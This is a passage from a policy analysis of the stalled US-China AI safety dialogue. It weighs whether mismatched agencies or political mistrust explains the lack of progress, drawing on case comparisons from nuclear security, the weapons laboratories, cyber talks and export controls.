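Two such agencies would be natural counterparts for testing and could also run the alert desks. But Congress would have to pass a law to create the US agency, and in Beijing the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT would each have reason to resist losing work to a new agency. Neither would be likely to gain control over its country's armed forces or intelligence services. The process could also be slow. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, but the separate nuclear safety regulator did not open until 1975.

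## Whether mismatch or mistrust explains the stalled talks

More than two years after Geneva, the United States and China have not published any procedure that their agencies could follow in an AI emergency. People who study the talks disagree about why. Bessent and He Lifeng could fix much of the problem with a technical working group if badly matched agencies are the cause, but such a group would have little to do if the governments don't trust each other enough to want results.

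### Three explanations

The Asia Society analysts argue that leaders may sincerely endorse a dialogue, but that unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up, the endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". They call this claim "deliberately bounded" because they also regard mistrust and strategic competition as fundamental. They think weak agencies may be the more immediate obstacle, and the way mistrust affects the talks in practice.

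Chris McGuire led policy on US-China AI issues at Biden's National Security Council and, according to the news site Domino Theory, worked on chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He put China eight months behind. He expects Chinese leaders to reject any serious limit, or break it later, as long as they think they can close the gap and don't fear American reprisals. He would restrict the talks to safety and tighten export controls at the same time, until China was far enough behind to want limits on American models. He concedes that a dialogue could build relationships for later negotiations.

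Chinese commentators are also suspicious of Washington. The state-affiliated commentary account Yuyuan Tantian warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls the main obstacles "less technical than political", because experts already discuss many of the issues in unofficial meetings. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. But she accepts part of the Asia Society's argument, because she thinks both countries have an expertise-authority gap. Karman Lucero blamed both governments, writing in Project Syndicate after the Geneva talks that they would continue to pay "lip service to dialogue".

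McGuire and Xiao agree that politics comes first but draw opposite conclusions about export controls. Domino Theory reported that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further than Xiao and would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

Sheehan expects less from agreements. He allows for some "light touch coordination", but doubts that either government will say, "We do X because you've promised to do it too." If he is right, each country's own regulators will decide most of what matters, and stalled talks are a smaller loss than they seem. He still thinks productive talks are possible, and leans toward starting with ways to test models for threats that cross borders.

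### Two readings of the Geneva delegation

The Asia Society analysts and McGuire both cite the Chinese diplomats at Geneva. For the analysts, sending generalists helped cause the failure. For McGuire it was a symptom, because Beijing wanted to complain about chip controls and sent people who could do that. (He also says that the Americans brought leading technical experts, which the analysts deny. He was in a good position to know, but he also has a reason to defend his old colleagues.)

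Four people who attended said that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). This could reflect either mismatch, if the delegates were diplomats who could not judge a technical warning, or mistrust, if they had instructions to talk about something else. In the same article, Jake Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

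The Geneva talks alone can't show which explanation is right, because the agencies were badly matched and the governments also wanted different things. Cases in which the agencies matched closely are more useful.

### The nuclear security centre

According to China Daily (2016), President Hu Jintao proposed in April 2010 a training centre in China for nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage. The following January, he and President Obama agreed that their countries would build it together.

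The US Energy Department worked with the China Atomic Energy Authority, China's civilian nuclear agency. Both had engineers, a budget and a mandate for the subject. Staff from the two agencies and three American national laboratories wrote a joint paper about their collaboration, *An Overview of the Collaboration between the China Atomic Energy Authority* (Yaegle, Marlow and colleagues, 2016).

US Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz and Vice Premier Ma Kai attended the opening of the nuclear security centre outside Beijing on 18 March 2016. Both countries had helped pay for the centre, which could train about 2,000 people a year from China and the rest of the Asia-Pacific, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016). Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that trainees learn to test security equipment, detect intruders,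 respond to attacks and stop smuggling. The two governments also started an annual dialogue on nuclear security, first held that February, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

A smaller project paired US and Chinese laboratories directly. China had supplied five countries with small research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium, and in 2009 the two governments agreed to convert them to safer fuel. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a test facility in China, while China would pay for the conversions, according to Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Argonne National Laboratory and the China Institute of Atomic Energy converted the reactor in Ghana in 2017 and the one in Nigeria in 2018. As of June 2020, they had not converted those in Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

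In 2018 the Trump administration heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China. According to Pan's history of the two countries' nuclear diplomacy, it cited technology theft and the risk that China would put American reactor technology to military use. On 11 October, two Energy Department procurement chiefs notified the managers of laboratory sites, including Argonne, in *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (Bashista and Hamilton, 2018). Nigeria's converted reactor still started up three weeks later. In *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* (Ford, 2019), an assistant secretary of state presented civil nuclear cooperation as a case study in how to compete with Beijing.

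The restrictions covered exports, not the training of guards, but the official talks on nuclear security have also stopped, which NTI blames on strategic competition. The Chinese state centre still runs the building, and in July 2026 it hosted Chinese and American experts there for an unofficial dialogue.

The agencies were no worse matched in 2018 than in 2016, so mismatch cannot explain the interruption. American policy, however, had changed. The close match probably helps explain why the centre was built, because once the presidents had agreed, the two agencies could do most of the work with their own staff.

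### The weapons laboratories

The centre left out China's military nuclear sites, but weapons scientists had tried to cooperate on those in the 1990s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Los Alamos, which he then directed, and the other American weapons laboratories worked with the academy that designs China's warheads on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Few US and Chinese institutions could be more closely matched in expertise.

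In 1999 a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets. Congress and US agencies discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to work with its Chinese civilian counterparts.

By late 2003 relations had improved, and Linton Brooks, who ran the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, wrote to propose resuming the work. General Qian Shaojun, the head of China's weapons research, wanted the letter to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks tried several times in 2005 and 2006, but he could get others in the Bush administration to accept only "legal", not "beneficial". Obama said he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration didn't write the statement Qian wanted either,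 and the two countries' weapons laboratories have not worked together since.

The scientists were well matched, and senior officials on both sides wanted their work to resume, but it did not. Brooks lacked the authority to write one sentence, and his colleagues refused to allow it because they distrusted China. This closely matches the Asia Society analysts' description of mistrust taking effect through the limits on an official's power.

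McGuire could also find support here. A former head of the Chinese academy, Hu Side, told Hecker that it wanted to cooperate on basic science partly because that was a cheaper way to improve its own. An official American panel concluded in 1999 that China had obtained classified warhead information through espionage. But the Americans were also learning things they wanted to know, including what China's weapons complex looked like from the inside. Each side used the channel for its own purposes, and it still worked for several years. (Hecker and Pan both favour cooperation and are writing a history of the civilian side together, so their accounts are not independent.)

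### Matching in finance

Agencies can match closely in one field and poorly in another. In 2023 the US Treasury started economic and financial working groups with China's Finance Ministry and central bank, its natural counterparts on those subjects. The Treasury's match with the Finance Ministry may be why Vice Finance Minister Liao Min helped set up the AI dialogue in spring 2026. Sheehan thought Liao's ministry might keep a coordinating role, but it could do little to help the Treasury with model testing.

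### Comparing the cases

The third column reflects what leaders said or did before the outcome, as far as outsiders can tell.

| Case | How well the agencies matched | How much leaders wanted a result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military maritime talks, from 1998 | Well, within a narrow mandate | Somewhat, on both sides | Mostly regular meetings; China cancelled them in 2022 |
| Weapons laboratories, from the 1990s | Very well | Enough to begin; later support did not produce the letter Beijing wanted | Joint work until 1999; never resumed |
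| Reactor conversions, from 2009 | Very well | Both agreed and shared the cost | Conversions in Ghana and Nigeria |
| Nuclear security centre, from 2010 | Very well | Strongly; Hu proposed it | Open since 2016; official talks have stopped |
| Diplomats' cyber group, 2013–14 | Badly | Washington more than Beijing | Ended when the US indicted PLA officers |
| Meng Jianzhu's cyber talks, 2015 | Well | Strongly; Beijing feared sanctions | A promise on commercial theft in four days |
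| Cybercrime dialogue, 2015–17 | Well for police work, badly for espionage | Strongly at first | Casework and a hotline; later thefts; no meetings after 2017 |
| End-use checks, 2020–22 | Well | Little on the Chinese side | No checks for more than two years |
| End-use checks, 2022–23 | The same agencies | More, after BIS threatened Chinese companies | More than 130 checks in a year |
| Export control exchange, 2023 | Well | Little; Washington ruled out bargaining | Explanations, but little restraint |
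| Arms control talks, 2023 | Badly | Washington more than Beijing | One round |
| Geneva AI talks, 2024 | Badly | Both wanted to meet, for different purposes | One round |
| Lima statement, 2024 | The presidents dealt with each other | Both, after a year of negotiation | One shared sentence; no known order to carry it out |
| Treasury-led AI dialogue, 2026 | Well in rank, badly in expertise | Both want a dialogue; less clear that either wants limits | A name, a purpose and a promised alert channel |

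Closely matched agencies had both good and bad results. The most informative cases are those where the pairing stayed the same but the result changed. The end-use checks resumed, partly because pandemic travel restrictions ended. Lloyd Austin and Dong Jun met in May 2024 but not that November. The nuclear agencies built a centre together and then stopped meeting officially. Political decisions help explain all three changes, which supports those who doubt that mismatch explains whether officials meet at all.

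Matching seems to matter more for what officials achieve when they meet than for whether their leaders let them meet. Of the two cyber channels that Obama and Xi created in September 2015, the police dialogue handled real cases, while the diplomats' group on norms apparently met only once. The presidents may have cared less about norms, but the police could also do most of their work without consulting intelligence or military officials.

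### Limits of the comparison

The table has only 14 rows, and their subjects differ in important ways. Success with the nuclear centre may be weak evidence about AI, because guarding uranium better doesn't help either country overtake the other, whereas a serious discussion of how to test a model might reveal what the model can do.

The leaders' wishes are also hard to observe. If we conclude from every failure that the leaders didn't want the talks to succeed, we have no way to test whether the sceptics are right.

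A more serious difficulty is that leaders choose the counterparts. Beijing may have sent a diplomat to the arms control talks precisely because he knew little about warheads. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defends AI talks as a way for Washington to see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Her argument is sensible for Americans, but a Chinese official who read it might likewise keep China's best engineers out of the talks. In such cases mistrust causes the mismatch, so it would be a mistake to count the mismatch as a separate cause.

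China's absence from a meeting of national AI safety institutes supports both explanations. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* notes that Washington held the meeting in San Francisco in late 2024 and did not invite China. China had no such institute to send, but it is far from certain that the Americans would have welcomed one.

Cooperation can also produce good counterparts. Pan writes that from 1981 the United States helped China build its nuclear safety regulation almost from scratch. By the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at American agencies and laboratories, and some later took senior posts at home. So the close match behind the training centre had taken about thirty years of political support to create. This weakens the idea that matching works by itself, but suggests that AI officials could become better counterparts if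 their leaders let them meet for long enough.

The comparison includes no case in which both leaders clearly wanted a demanding agreement and only the mismatch between their agencies prevented it. Such a case would best support the Asia Society analysts' argument, and the present dialogue could become one if the leaders turn out to want more than a dialogue.

### What each position predicts

If the Asia Society analysts are right, the dialogue will produce little beyond announcements until technical officials join it. Progress should then follow, perhaps within the one to two years the analysts expect the process to take. It would be strong evidence for their view if CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration formed a testing group and agreed on what counts as a serious incident while their governments were still quarrelling over tariffs. If the group met several times and the definition stayed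 vague, that would be evidence against it.

McGuire predicts that Beijing will accept nothing that slows it down, whoever attends the talks. The evidence so far is mixed. Beijing did not suspend the dialogue when the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in November, so it does not seem to be attending only in the hope of getting chips. But neither Beijing nor Washington has publicly accepted a limit on its models. ChinaTechNews reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

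The two camps also disagree about what more pressure would do. McGuire thinks a wider gap would eventually make Beijing bargain seriously. Paul Triolo, whose work the Asia Society analysts draw on, thinks publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder, according to Domino Theory. Bessent, whose view is closer to McGuire's, told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were ahead.

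Sheehan's forecast is the safest of the three and the hardest to test. He would expect new safety rules to come from China's standards committee and from reviews in Washington, with the dialogue helping each side borrow methods from the other. Chinese regulators might adopt a test that American companies used first, or the reverse. But engineers can copy a test from a published paper, so its adoption would not prove that the dialogue had helped.

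Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal as tests of the détente. If the trade truce lapses in January and the AI talks stop while the same officials are in charge on both sides, politics will be the more likely cause. If the governments have set up a technical group by then and it keeps meeting, the case for better-matched counterparts will be much stronger.
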